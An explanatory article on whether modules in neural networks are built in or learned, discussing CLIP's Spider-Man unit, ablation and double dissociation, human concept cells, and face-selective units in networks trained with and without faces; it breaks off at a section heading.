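# Learned and built-in modularity in neural networks, from CLIP's Spider-Man neuron to language models

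## What is built in, what is learned, and what counts as a module

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure changes these numbers a little at a time, over many examples, until the program's outputs are good enough for its purpose. Researchers who look inside a trained network often find parts that respond to one concept or serve one kind of task, although nobody programmed those parts. Modularity is the division of a system into specialised parts, and philosophers and psychologists have argued since the early 1980s about where the parts of the human mind come from. The question is easier to study in artificial networks, because their builders know what they put in and can change it and train again.

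### Units, weights and training

The element of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. One common function turns negative sums into zero, so that for two inputs the output is

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b the bias. With weights of 2 and −1, a bias of 0 and inputs of 3 and 1, the output is 5. This output is the unit's activation. It differs from one input to the next, whereas the weights stay put once training is over. Units usually sit in layers. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, every later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer's activations are the network's answer.

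Training usually starts from random weights. The procedure runs an example through the network, and a formula, the objective, turns the output into a single number, the loss, which is large when the output is bad. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. The procedure moves every weight a small step the other way:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

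where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and a large network goes through a great many such steps. Nothing in the rule refers to faces, superheroes or grammar. If a unit ends up responding to faces, either its random starting weights already leaned that way or a long run of small corrections, each of them an attempt to lower the loss on some examples, pushed it there.

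Three things are in place before training starts: the architecture (how many units there are and which can connect to which), the objective, and the initial weights. "Built in" refers to these three, and "learned" refers to whatever training produces by changing the weights. Builders also choose the training data, but the data are a separate ingredient, because collecting photographs with people in them is different from writing a face detector.

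The boundary between built in and learned is less clear than those definitions suggest. Initial weights count as built in even though nobody designed them, since they usually come from a random number generator. An architecture can also determine that a part will exist without determining what it will do. The survey *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) points to three sorts of modularity in AI. Layers are modules by construction. Mixture-of-experts models have separate blocks, called experts, in their architecture, and training decides what each one handles. Induction heads, which are small mechanisms in language models that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, emerge in training with no block set aside for them. Layers can therefore be called simply built in, and induction heads perhaps simply learned, but the experts' separation is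 built in while their functions are learned.

### Structural and functional modules

Salatiello calls a system modular if the elements within each subsystem are strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the elements of other subsystems. This definition concerns wiring, so a researcher can look for a structural module, a group of units more densely connected to one another than to the rest, without knowing what any unit does. The survey adds that modules are typically also specialised, exchange information only when needed, and can mostly do their work without the others. Showing that a module has these functional properties requires separate evidence.

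The same survey gives a formal definition. A model f is modular if one can write it as

f(x) = φ(m₁(x), m₂(x), …, m_M(x))

where each m is a module and φ combines their outputs. This is useful notation for networks that someone designed in pieces. As a test of whether a trained network has modules it is far too generous: take a single module, the whole network, let φ pass its output along unchanged, and every network qualifies. One could equally count each unit in a layer as a module and let φ be all the layers above.

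A functional module is a part of a network whose removal harms one function and largely spares others. Functional and structural modules need not coincide, because the units that together support one ability may be scattered across a layer, and a tight cluster of units may contribute to everything the network does.

Optimising a network is also not enough to divide it into structural modules. The Alignment Forum post *Introduction* opens by contrasting organisms, which have a separate heart and liver, with neural networks produced by genetic algorithms (programs that mutate candidate solutions and keep the best), which tend to lack any such division. Salatiello reports two sets of simulations in which the division did appear. Kashtan and Alon (2005) obtained modular networks by changing the environment over time so that the same subtasks returned in new combinations. Clune and colleagues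 (2013) obtained them in a constant environment by penalising connections. In the terms used for trained networks, the pressure came from something like the data in Kashtan and Alon's case and from something like the objective in Clune's, though the analogy is loose because these were simulations of evolution and not of gradient descent. A builder can therefore build in a pressure towards modularity without specifying which modules will form.

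### Why selectivity is not enough

Selectivity is the easiest property of a unit to measure. It is how much more strongly the unit responds to one category of input than to others. But a unit that responds to faces and little else may not be the network's face module, as a toy network can illustrate.

Suppose a network with four units, A to D, receives a photograph of either a face or a car. It computes a face score, B + D, and a car score, C + D. A score above 8 counts as finding that object. Unit A receives input from the photograph, but its outgoing weights are zero. Removing a unit here means setting its activation to zero.

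| Unit | Activation on a face | Activation on a car | Faces, after removal | Cars, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | found | found |
| B | 6 | 0 | missed | found |
| C | 0 | 6 | found | missed |
| D | 4 | 4 | missed | missed |

Unit A has the strongest preference for faces, but it does nothing, because no later part of the network uses the information about faces in its activation. Unit D has no selectivity, yet without it the network misses both faces and cars. Only removal identifies B as the unit that the network needs for finding faces and for nothing else.

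Ablation means switching off or replacing a part's activation to see what the network can no longer do. It is a stronger test than selectivity because it intervenes on the activation and so tests how the rest of the network uses it, which observing the unit alone cannot do. But a single ablation can still mislead. Suppose a researcher had removed only B, and performance dropped on faces but not on cars. B might serve faces, or faces might simply be the harder task, so that damage anywhere would affect them first. Removing C, which harms performance on cars but not faces, rules out the second explanation, because no single ranking of the tasks by difficulty predicts both results. This pattern, in which removing one part harms one function but not another and removing a different part does the reverse, is called a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have long reasoned in the same way from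 patients with different brain injuries.

Even so, ablation results depend on which units are removed and what value replaces their output. If the network had a second copy of B feeding the face score, removing either copy alone would not change the result (6 + 4 is still above 8). Only removing both would show that the face score depends on them, so a null result for one unit is weak evidence about a group. Setting D to zero ruins both tasks, but many researchers instead replace an activation with its average over the data. D always outputs 4, so this replacement changes nothing and makes D look useless. Both results are correct, because zeroing D tests whether the tasks depend on its output at all, while averaging tests whether they depend on that output varying with the picture.

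### A forum exchange about modules nobody wrote

The contrast between learned and built-in modularity came up in an argument about how humans acquire their morality and whether an AI could acquire it in the same way. *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals*, published on 24 January 2023, is an edited transcript of a 2022 chatroom conversation between Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Yudkowsky cited the Wason card task and the supposed cheater-detection module as evidence that people are not blank slates.

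In the comment thread under *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, one reader was surprised that he would still use that example. The reader supposed that GPT, OpenAI's family of text-predicting models, would show "learned modularity", with modules that reflect the structure of the training data, "rather than innately encoded modularity". The reader pointed to the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images and their captions. One could say that CLIP has a Spider-Man module, but nobody wrote code to ensure that it would. The reader suggested that people's results on psychological tasks might likewise come from modular structure that they learn from experience within a lifetime, and that evolution need not have wired in. The reader said this was a shift of intuition over several years, not a worked-out argument, and might be mistaken.

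A commenter replied in the same thread that this conflated two topics. If the genome builds one large learning algorithm, which gradually produces a trained model in the animal's brain, that model may or may not turn out to be modular. The commenter considered this an interesting question but said either answer is compatible with the general-learning hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about what the genome builds. On the rival view, the genome would build separate algorithms for intuitive physics, intuitive biology, social relations and so on, each with some learning of its own.

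The reply's logic is right, because finding a module in a trained brain or network does not show that anything specialised was there at the start. This affects how to read every result on artificial networks. A narrower version of the original comment still holds. If learning alone can produce modules, then finding that adults have a module for some task is no longer good evidence that evolution supplied it. CLIP can weaken that inference, but it cannot show how human brains develop.

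What is built in can be hard to separate from what is learned. A commenter in the thread also suggested that an inborn tendency to pay attention to faces might be enough to fill a child's experience with social information, and that this experience might be enough to produce a module for social reasoning. The built-in part would then be tiny and contain nothing about social reasoning, and would work by changing the data the child learns from.

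### The older dispute

Two positions underlie this exchange. The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the modern idea of a mental module its standard form in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He limited it to the low-level systems underlying perception and language, according to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Modularity of Mind*. The entry's current version (2009) says that evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, adopted a less strict notion of a module and argued that the mind has far more modules than Fodor allowed. On this view, called evolved modularity, much of the machinery of thought is innate, and learning mostly adjusts it and supplies it with facts.

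Some theorists define a mental module by its inability to use information from the rest of the mind, and others by its restriction to a single subject. Both notions are easy to confuse with that of a functional module in a neural network, which doesn't have to meet either condition or be built in.

The opposing position is the universal learning machine, as Jacob Cannell called it in a forum essay. Cannell held that all significant mental algorithms are learned, and that only the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are innate. Much of the support comes from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery that the cortex has a similar layout throughout, which suggests that one general procedure is applied to different inputs. A common objection is that a general learner would be slow and inefficient, so evolution would have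 produced special-purpose devices more easily. Cannell replied that a small general learner is easy to specify and can sit alongside innate devices, such as those in the brainstem. He also thought that neuroscience had more or less settled the matter, which seems too strong, because tissue with a uniform layout could still begin life with different connections in different places.

Both camps, then, accept some innate structure and some learning. They disagree about how much task-specific content the genome carries. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky estimated how much of the genome describes the brain's wiring. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each one of four letters, which comes to 750 megabytes. He supposed that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the remainder concerns the wiring of neurons, leaving about 7.5 megabytes for a brain of 100 trillion synapses. The fractions are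 guesses, but even the full 750 megabytes could not list that many connections one by one. One participant in the thread pictured the 7.5 megabytes as containing learning algorithms, network architectures, a reward function and some reflexes, much like a machine-learning engineer's code repository. A compact detector for one kind of social situation might also fit. The estimate rules out a genome that specifies every weight, but it doesn't settle how much task-specific content the genome carries.

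The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in *Beyond Modularity* that modules can be the outcome of development, a view that fits neither camp neatly. On her account, an infant starts with modest biases towards certain kinds of input, and specialised systems form gradually as the child processes that input. The adult's modules may therefore be real but a poor guide to what was present at birth.

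### Four questions for any supposed module

Researchers can tell these possibilities apart in artificial networks because they can repeat a network's training with one factor changed. Four questions are the most useful for separating them.

1. **What did the builders fix before training?** The answer covers the architecture, the objective and the initial weights, including any weights carried over from an earlier round of training.
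2. **What did the data contain?** Photographs of faces with names attached supply more than photographs alone, and text supplies descriptions of things that the network never sees.
3. **What changes when researchers alter either of them?** A single finished network cannot show whether a part came from the data or from the design. It takes a comparison: the same architecture without faces in its data, the same data under another objective, or the network as it stood before any training.
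4. **What fails when researchers remove the part, and what survives?** The survivors count as much as the failures. In the toy network the loss of D makes faces unrecognisable, and D is still no face module, because the cars go with them.

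## CLIP's Spider-Man neuron

The Spider-Man neuron mentioned in the forum exchange is a unit in CLIP, a model OpenAI announced in January 2021 that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. Two OpenAI researchers, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh, came across it in the trained model while looking through the pictures that activated particular units most strongly.

### Two encoders and one objective

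CLIP consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of a few hundred numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. An embedding works like an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

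Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders together on a matching task. The procedure takes a batch of N pictures with their N captions and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption. It then changes the weights so that the N true pairs become more similar and the N² − N false pairs less so. The objective is called contrastive because the loss depends on these comparisons within the batch. Write uᵢ for the embedding of picture i and vⱼ for the embedding of caption j, both scaled to length 1. The score of a pair is

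sᵢⱼ = (uᵢ · vⱼ) / τ

where τ, the temperature, is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights. The loss over the batch is

L = −(1/2N) · Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The fraction in the first logarithm is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption for picture i, out of all the captions in the batch. The fraction in the second is the probability of the right picture for caption i.

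Suppose that N is 2 and that a half-trained CLIP produces these similarities:

| Picture | "Spider-Man at the comics fair" | "Our week by the sea" |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a Spider-Man costume | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Beach | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With τ at 0.1, the scores are ten times as large, so the first row becomes 5 and 4 and the second becomes 3 and 6. The costume picture is matched to its own caption with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴) = 0.73, and the beach picture to its own with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e³) = 0.95. Down the columns, each caption is matched to its own picture with probability 0.88. The loss is the average of the four negative logarithms, about 0.15. Gradient descent pushes the 0.5 and the 0.6 up and the other two numbers down. It pushes more than twice as hard on the 0.4 as on the 0.3, because the costume picture and the sea caption are the false pair most easily mistaken for a true one. If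 the true pairs later reach 0.8 and the false ones fall to 0.1, the loss is about 0.001.

The real batches held 32,768 pairs, so each image had one correct caption and 32,767 incorrect ones. A batch that large will often include other people in costume, so recognizing "a person" or "something red" is no longer enough to pick out the right caption. The objective rewards recognizing anything in the picture that distinguishes the right caption from the others, and the identity of a famous character does this very well.

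CLIP's training objective also rewards abstraction. People write "Spider-Man" under film stills, comic panels, posters and photographs of children at parties. The text encoder tends to give these captions similar embeddings, so the loss falls if the image encoder maps these very different pictures to embeddings that point in a similar direction. A unit near the end of the image encoder that responds to all of them is one compact way to do this. A combination of fifty units would work just as well, because the loss depends only on the final embedding. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) argue similarly that CLIP needs high-level features to succeed at its objective, and they find it surprising that some of these features sit in a single unit.

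### What OpenAI fixed and what the data contained

Radford and colleagues chose CLIP's architecture, its objective and the method of drawing its starting weights. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture used in GPT. They trained eight versions of the image encoder, five of them ResNets, a common kind of convolutional network. The Spider-Man unit is in the version called RN50x4, which uses about four times the computing power of a standard 50-layer ResNet. They used no weights from any earlier network and gave CLIP no list of categories. A classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has one output unit for each class, assigned by its builders. CLIP has no such outputs, and no part of its design is specific to spiders or superheroes.

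The choice of data was less neutral because it favoured well-known names. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs from the internet by searching for captions that contained one of 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia and the title of every Wikipedia article above a certain search volume. They took at most 20,000 pairs for each query. The average was 800, so a popular name's own search could supply up to 25 times the average. Spider-Man was presumably on the list. Probably nobody at OpenAI considered him specifically, but the automatic selection rule ensured that the data contained many examples of him.

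### Unit 244

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Olah and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder. Each unit in this layer is a filter that the network applies at every position in the image, so its output is a small map of activations. One more layer combines the positions into the embedding. In the CLIP model RN50x4, the last convolutional layer has about 2,560 units, and the Spider-Man unit is number 244.

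Unit 244 responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes. It also responds to comics and drawings of the character, spider-themed icons, and a picture of the printed word "spider". The word reaches the unit as pixels, because CLIP doesn't use its text encoder to compute image embeddings. Goh and colleagues contrast unit 244 with a unit in Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responds to photographs of faces but hardly to drawings of faces and not to text. They call units like 244 multimodal because each responds to a thing, drawings of it, and its written name.

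They relied on two methods. The simpler one is to run a large collection of pictures through the network and look at those that give the unit its highest activations, the dataset examples. Feature visualisation constructs a picture instead. It starts from an arbitrary image, keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels x a little at a time in the direction that raises the unit's activation a:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

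When a unit responds to photographs, drawings and words, the resulting image tends to mix them all or show only one. To get a separate image for each theme, such as faces, logos or text, Goh and colleagues collected example pictures of the theme, trained a simple classifier to recognise it from the activations of earlier layers, and added a term to the objective that favours pictures of that theme. They also made pictures of English words and ranked the words by how strongly each unit responded.

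All of these methods rely on a unit's strongest activations, but a unit can respond to other things at moderate activations, which are far more common. For three other units, Goh and colleagues sampled pictures at every level of activation and sorted them by hand. They labelled about 650 pictures for one of these, a Donald Trump unit. Over 90% of the pictures with an activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump. At lower activations, the unit responded to his associates, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Its input was strongly negative for photographs of Martin Luther King and for rainbow flags. Goh and colleagues did not do this analysis for unit 244, so the evidence for it comes from its strongest responses.

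### Human concept cells

OpenAI compared unit 244 with a cell in the brain of an epilepsy patient. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight patients who had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, to help doctors locate the source of their seizures. The researchers showed them pictures of people, animals, objects and buildings and recorded 993 signals, about a third from single cells and the rest from small groups of cells that the electrodes could not separate. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing. Only 8 responded to both a person and the person's written name. One cell in the hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed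 as Catwoman and the letters of her name.

More recent recordings confirm that such cells exist. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,415 signals from 17 patients and found 86 that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown and to its written name.

Unit 244 only loosely resembles the Halle Berry cell. That cell did not respond to other women dressed as Catwoman, so it was responding to the person rather than the costume. Unit 244 responds to the Spider-Man costume, spiders and the word "spider", so it seems to represent a theme more than a person. But human cells can also respond to associated things. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes a well-known cell that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

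*An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a similar case from 2009, a cell that responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against interpreting their result as one cell per concept. They had found pictures that activated these cells in sessions of about half an hour, using fewer than a hundred images. Finding them so quickly would be very lucky if each cell responded to only one thing, so each probably responds to several.

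Feucht, who co-wrote *Neuron Interpretation*, finds the analogy with CLIP odd. She notes that the Halle Berry result is contentious and that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-authored it, has come to doubt this line of work.

A human cell's response to Halle Berry is presumably learned rather than innate. Quian Quiroga and colleagues suggest that such responses come from encountering many different pictures and words connected with the same person, which is close to what CLIP's training provides. They also mention that patients who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images normally. A cell that responds to Halle Berry however she is presented may therefore matter little for seeing her and more for remembering her.

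### How typical unit 244 is

Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 units from the last convolutional layer. They judged 38 of them interpretable, or 76%, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 9 (18%) were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated concepts, and the researchers could make no sense of the remaining 3 (6%). They made these judgements themselves from each unit's strongest responses, so the 76% is probably too high.

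Some of the polysemantic units responded to concepts that seemed suspiciously related. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which share little besides their opening letters. Goh and colleagues speculated that this unit formed early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart, but they had not ruled out coincidence.

Whether a unit responds to one concept or several depends partly on who labels it. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to airplanes and airports, which could count as two concepts or as one, aviation. Unit 244 is ambiguous in the same way, since spiders and Spider-Man could count as an animal and a fictional man or as a single spider theme. Polysemanticity is also hard to measure without human labels. *CoE* (2025) found more of it in a CLIP ResNet-50 than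 in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but the test images came from ImageNet, which is unlike CLIP's training data, and the paper names this mismatch as a likely cause.

### Why Trump, Australia and Spider-Man

A unit that responds to a costume, a comic and a printed word is unlikely to come from the network's random starting weights. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran the same inputs through pairs of separately trained networks and looked for units that were each other's closest match by activation correlation. They found many such pairs in trained networks but hardly any in untrained ones, regardless of size.

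The training data clearly affect which units a model learns. Donald Trump was the only person for whom Goh and colleagues found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. The other people with units varied from model to model, though prominent people and those who provoke strong reactions seemed more likely to have one. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues guess that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton unit. This is plausible, but they didn't train a model on older data to test it. Units with prejudiced associations are also evidence that the data matter, since no engineer would have wanted to build them. OpenAI found a unit for the Middle East that responds to terrorism and one for immigration that responds to Latin America.

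However, frequency alone doesn't predict which units form. Every model had a unit for Australia but only some had one for the United Kingdom, even though English-language captions are unlikely to mention Australia more often. Goh and colleagues suggest that the UK fits naturally into a larger category. In models without a UK unit, a unit for Europe seemed to cover it. Australia is both a country and a continent, so it has no similar category to fit into. On this view, a concept gets its own unit if it is common, useful for matching captions, and hard to merge with another concept.

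The models shared their training data, so the differences between them must come from something else. Goh and colleagues call the outcome stochastic, which suggests that it depends on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. But the models also differed in size, so some of what looks like chance could be an effect of size. To isolate chance, someone would have to train the same architecture several times on the same data and change only the random seed.

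CLIP's features don't seem to depend much on the contrastive form of its objective. Radford and colleagues first trained an image encoder and a Transformer to predict the words of each caption. They abandoned this approach because it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simpler word-predicting method. Changing that simpler method to a contrastive one made it a further four times more efficient. Goh and colleagues looked at an early version of CLIP with a word-predicting objective and found that its features seemed "pretty similar". Although no measurement supports this impression, it suggests that the link between pictures and captions is what matters, and that several ways of enforcing it would work. A comparison with a network trained on the same pictures without captions is still missing.

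Dravid and colleagues come closest to it. Their vision models included OpenCLIP, an open counterpart of CLIP, and models trained without captions, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They found matching units across these objectives too. However, they compared the models on generated pictures of ImageNet classes, so the comparison covers ordinary objects and does not show whether a network trained without captions would connect a man in a costume with a printed word.

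They also found a regularity in the numbers. The count of shared units grows with the total number of units x roughly as

R = c · x^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

so a network with twice as many units has 1.4 to 1.6 times as many shared ones, and their share of the total falls. Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition. Concepts differ in how much they help to reduce the loss, and there are more concepts than units. The most helpful get a unit nearly to themselves in every network, while the others share units in combinations that differ from one network to the next.

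If that is right, it would explain much of what Goh and colleagues saw. Trump would be far above the threshold, most other celebrities would be near it, where the outcome depends on luck and size, and many concepts would be below it. San Francisco may be one of these. OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP could often tell that their own photographs came from San Francisco, sometimes down to the neighbourhood, but they searched for a San Francisco unit and found none. The information also didn't break down neatly into units for things like "California" and "city". They concluded that it must be in some pattern across many units. Applying the competition model to CLIP's celebrities is a conjecture, since Dravid and colleagues did not test it on them.

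### Whether one unit is a module

A removal experiment is needed to show that a unit is a functional module, and Goh and colleagues reported none for unit 244. The evidence that it is a Spider-Man module is therefore indirect.

Some of that evidence is favourable. Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear probe, a simple classifier that reads only a few of the finished network's activations, to sort pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It used about three units per class and had the right class among its first five guesses 56.4% of the time. That is poor by the field's standards, but a probe using so few units could hardly work at all if the information were spread evenly over the layer. The probe is a new classifier, though, and CLIP's own output may not depend on the same information. A second test showed that at least some image units do influence CLIP's output. For several emotions,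 Goh and colleagues took the unit that seemed to contribute most and artificially raised its activation while the network processed a blank picture. The score for the corresponding emotion word went up.

A unit that influences one word does not necessarily have a dedicated function. The same work on emotions found far fewer emotion units than emotion words, and CLIP represents the other emotions by combining units. Jealousy, for example, is roughly "success" plus "grumpy". Units also respond to things associated with their main subject, as the Trump unit does to Mike Pence. For this reason, Goh and colleagues were wary of the term "concept neuron", which they thought would lead people to read too much into the units. They preferred to think of the units as topics, which can be strongly or weakly present, as in a news article.

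CLIP's mistakes with written words show how broad a unit's topic can be. One unit for finance responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs, and OpenAI could get CLIP to classify a photograph of a dog as a piggy bank by writing dollar signs over it. Goh and colleagues tested these typographic attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Writing "trash" on a picture changed under 8% of its pixels but made "waste container" the top answer 95.4% of the time, and dollar signs produced "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. The training data probably contributed. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) traces this sensitivity to captions that repeat the words in the picture, since spotting those words is the quickest way to match the two.

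The most direct study of what individual units do in CLIP is by Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. They worked on versions of CLIP with a Vision Transformer, a different architecture from RN50x4, so their results carry over to unit 244 only by analogy. They explain why simple ablation works badly there. Many units carry the same concept, and later parts of the network compensate when one of them is missing. When they replaced all the activations in one layer with their averages, CLIP still classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they removed only the contribution that travels from that layer through the later attention heads to the output, and so gave the rest of the network no chance to compensate, accuracy fell to 29.6%. (Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the picture.)

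Following that route for each unit separately, they found that its effect on the embedding of a picture I is close to

x(I) · r + b

where r is a direction that belongs to the unit, b is a constant, and x(I) depends on the picture. For any one unit the effect was significant on fewer than 2% of pictures. This sounds like a specialist. But ImageNet has 1,000 equally common classes, so 2% of the pictures leaves room for about twenty of them, and the units used that room. When Gandelsman and colleagues broke down each direction r into the embeddings of words, most units turned out to stand for several things that had little to do with each other. One pointed towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

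To exploit these overlaps, they picked words that shared units with the wrong answer, had an image generator draw scenes containing them, and tested whether CLIP misclassified the pictures. In the most successful of five tasks, 22.7% of the pictures fooled CLIP, compared with 0.3% when they started from randomly chosen units. In the other four tasks, the rate was between 5% and 8%. The effect is modest, but it confirms that the unrelated concepts in a unit interfere with each other in CLIP's output, which a list of top pictures could not have shown.

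The closest evidence for unit 244's architecture comes from *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025), which studied the same last convolutional layer in RN50x16, a larger relative of RN50x4. Each unit in that layer feeds into several attention heads, and each head can pass on the unit's activation in a different direction. Reducing every unit's contribution to a single direction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.7% to 66.9%, but doing the same for every combination of a unit and a head did not lower it. One unit in the layer responded to butterflies, and its path through one particular head responded mostly to clothing with butterflies on it.

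A unit in this layer can thus affect the output in several ways at once, and removing it would remove all of those effects. Even the single paths were often polysemantic. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) looks for CLIP's concepts in directions within the attention heads' weights rather than in units.

A proper test of unit 244 would replace its activation with its average and measure how much worse the model gets at recognizing Spider-Man, real spiders, the printed word "spider" and other superheroes. It would then repeat this with a unit for another character, to look for a double dissociation. If only recognition of Spider-Man got worse, "module" would be a fair description of the unit. If recognition of spiders and the word got equally worse, the unit would serve a broader theme. If recognition barely changed, other units would probably be carrying the same information.

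## Face-selective units in networks trained with faces, without faces and not at all

Research on face-selective units comes closer to a controlled experiment than research on the Spider-Man neuron does. Researchers have looked for these units in image networks trained on pictures with faces, trained on pictures without faces, and not trained at all. Much of this work uses AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit takes input from the whole layer below. Because the architecture stays nearly the same, most of the differences between the conditions should come from the data and the training.

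Faces also matter in the older dispute over whether the mind's modules are inborn or learned. The human brain has a region, the fusiform face area, that responds far more to faces than to other things. Nativists can point to it as an inborn module, since a social animal depends on recognising faces. But people also see faces from birth, so a learning account predicts much the same adult brain. Nobody could raise a child without faces to find out which account is right, but researchers can train a network on photographs that contain none.

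### Networks trained with faces

Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, trained networks to recognise both faces and objects, and found that the networks divided into separate systems for the two. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, early processing is general and only the final stages have components dedicated to faces, as in the brain. A later paper, *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, describes a network of this kind. It uses VGG16, an architecture similar to AlexNet but deeper, and learned to name 1,714 people and 423 classes of object, with a single output layer for all 2,137.

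"We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who co-wrote the paper, told MIT News. This is true of the architecture, but the training objective is less neutral. In the network just described, 80% of the possible answers are people, so most of the training rewarded telling one face from another. The features that separate two similar faces probably help little in telling a lorry from a teapot, which would explain why training kept face and object features separate. Dobs and colleagues also found such segregation, to varying degrees, for other visual categories.

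Kanwisher concludes that the brain has a separate face system because that is what an optimised solution looks like. A nativist can agree, since evolution also optimises and could have produced the same division over many generations and passed it on in the genome. The experiment is good evidence that the division helps with the two tasks, but it doesn't show whether a brain learns it within one lifetime.

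Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, did without labels altogether. They trained an AlexNet on the 1.2 million pictures of ImageNet with an objective known as Barlow Twins. The procedure makes two altered versions of every picture, for instance by cropping it differently, and turns each version into an embedding. Let Cᵢⱼ be the correlation, over a batch of pictures, between the i-th number in one version's embedding and the j-th number in the other's. The loss is

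L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

The left sum is small when both versions of a picture get the same embedding, and the right sum is small when the numbers in the embedding carry different information. The parameter λ sets the balance between the two sums. The formula doesn't use categories. Many ImageNet pictures contain faces, but ImageNet has no class for them.

Prince and colleagues found selective units using a procedure from brain imaging. They ran pictures of faces, bodies, scenes, printed words and objects through the network and used a t-test to pick out units that responded more to one category than to the others. In the first of the three fully connected layers, 35.7% of the units were selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 14.6% in an AlexNet with random weights. Preferences in the random network were also about half as strong (an average t value of 6.6,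 against 13.4 after training). The selective units in the trained network kept their preferences on a second set of pictures, which were in colour and showed more varied objects, but those in the random network did not.

Some of the trained units preferred printed words, although the network never received a caption. A unit can therefore learn to respond to writing without a text encoder like CLIP's. Linking the word "spider" to a spider is harder, and a network trained only on pictures has few chances to learn it.

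Prince and colleagues also tested how removing the selective units they had found affected recognition. Their network had no output classes, so they first trained a simple classifier on its final activations to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, penalising large weights so that each class depended on only a few units. The classifier's first five guesses included the right class 61.5% of the time. They then set every face-selective unit in the network to zero and recorded how far accuracy fell for each class. They did the same for the units selective for bodies, for scenes and for words.

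Each removal produced a list of 1,000 losses. The correlation was −0.21 between the face and scene lists, −0.08 between the face and word lists, and 0.02 on average over all pairs. The four lists would have been strongly correlated if the losses reflected only how hard each class was. This double dissociation between groups of units is the best evidence in any of these studies that face-selective units have a distinct function. It is less clear what that function is, because ImageNet has no face class. The losses are in recognising other things, and they do not measure how much worse the network became at recognising faces.

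Face-selective units in networks share more with face-selective brain regions than a strong response to faces. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) used the same procedure to find face- and scene-selective units in people's brains and in networks trained without labels. They then compared the responses to a wide range of pictures that tested preferences for curvature, animacy, real-world size, face shape and spatial layout. The network units reproduced most of the effects known from the brain. Innate face machinery is therefore not needed to explain these finer preferences, although the brain could still have some.

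### Networks trained without faces

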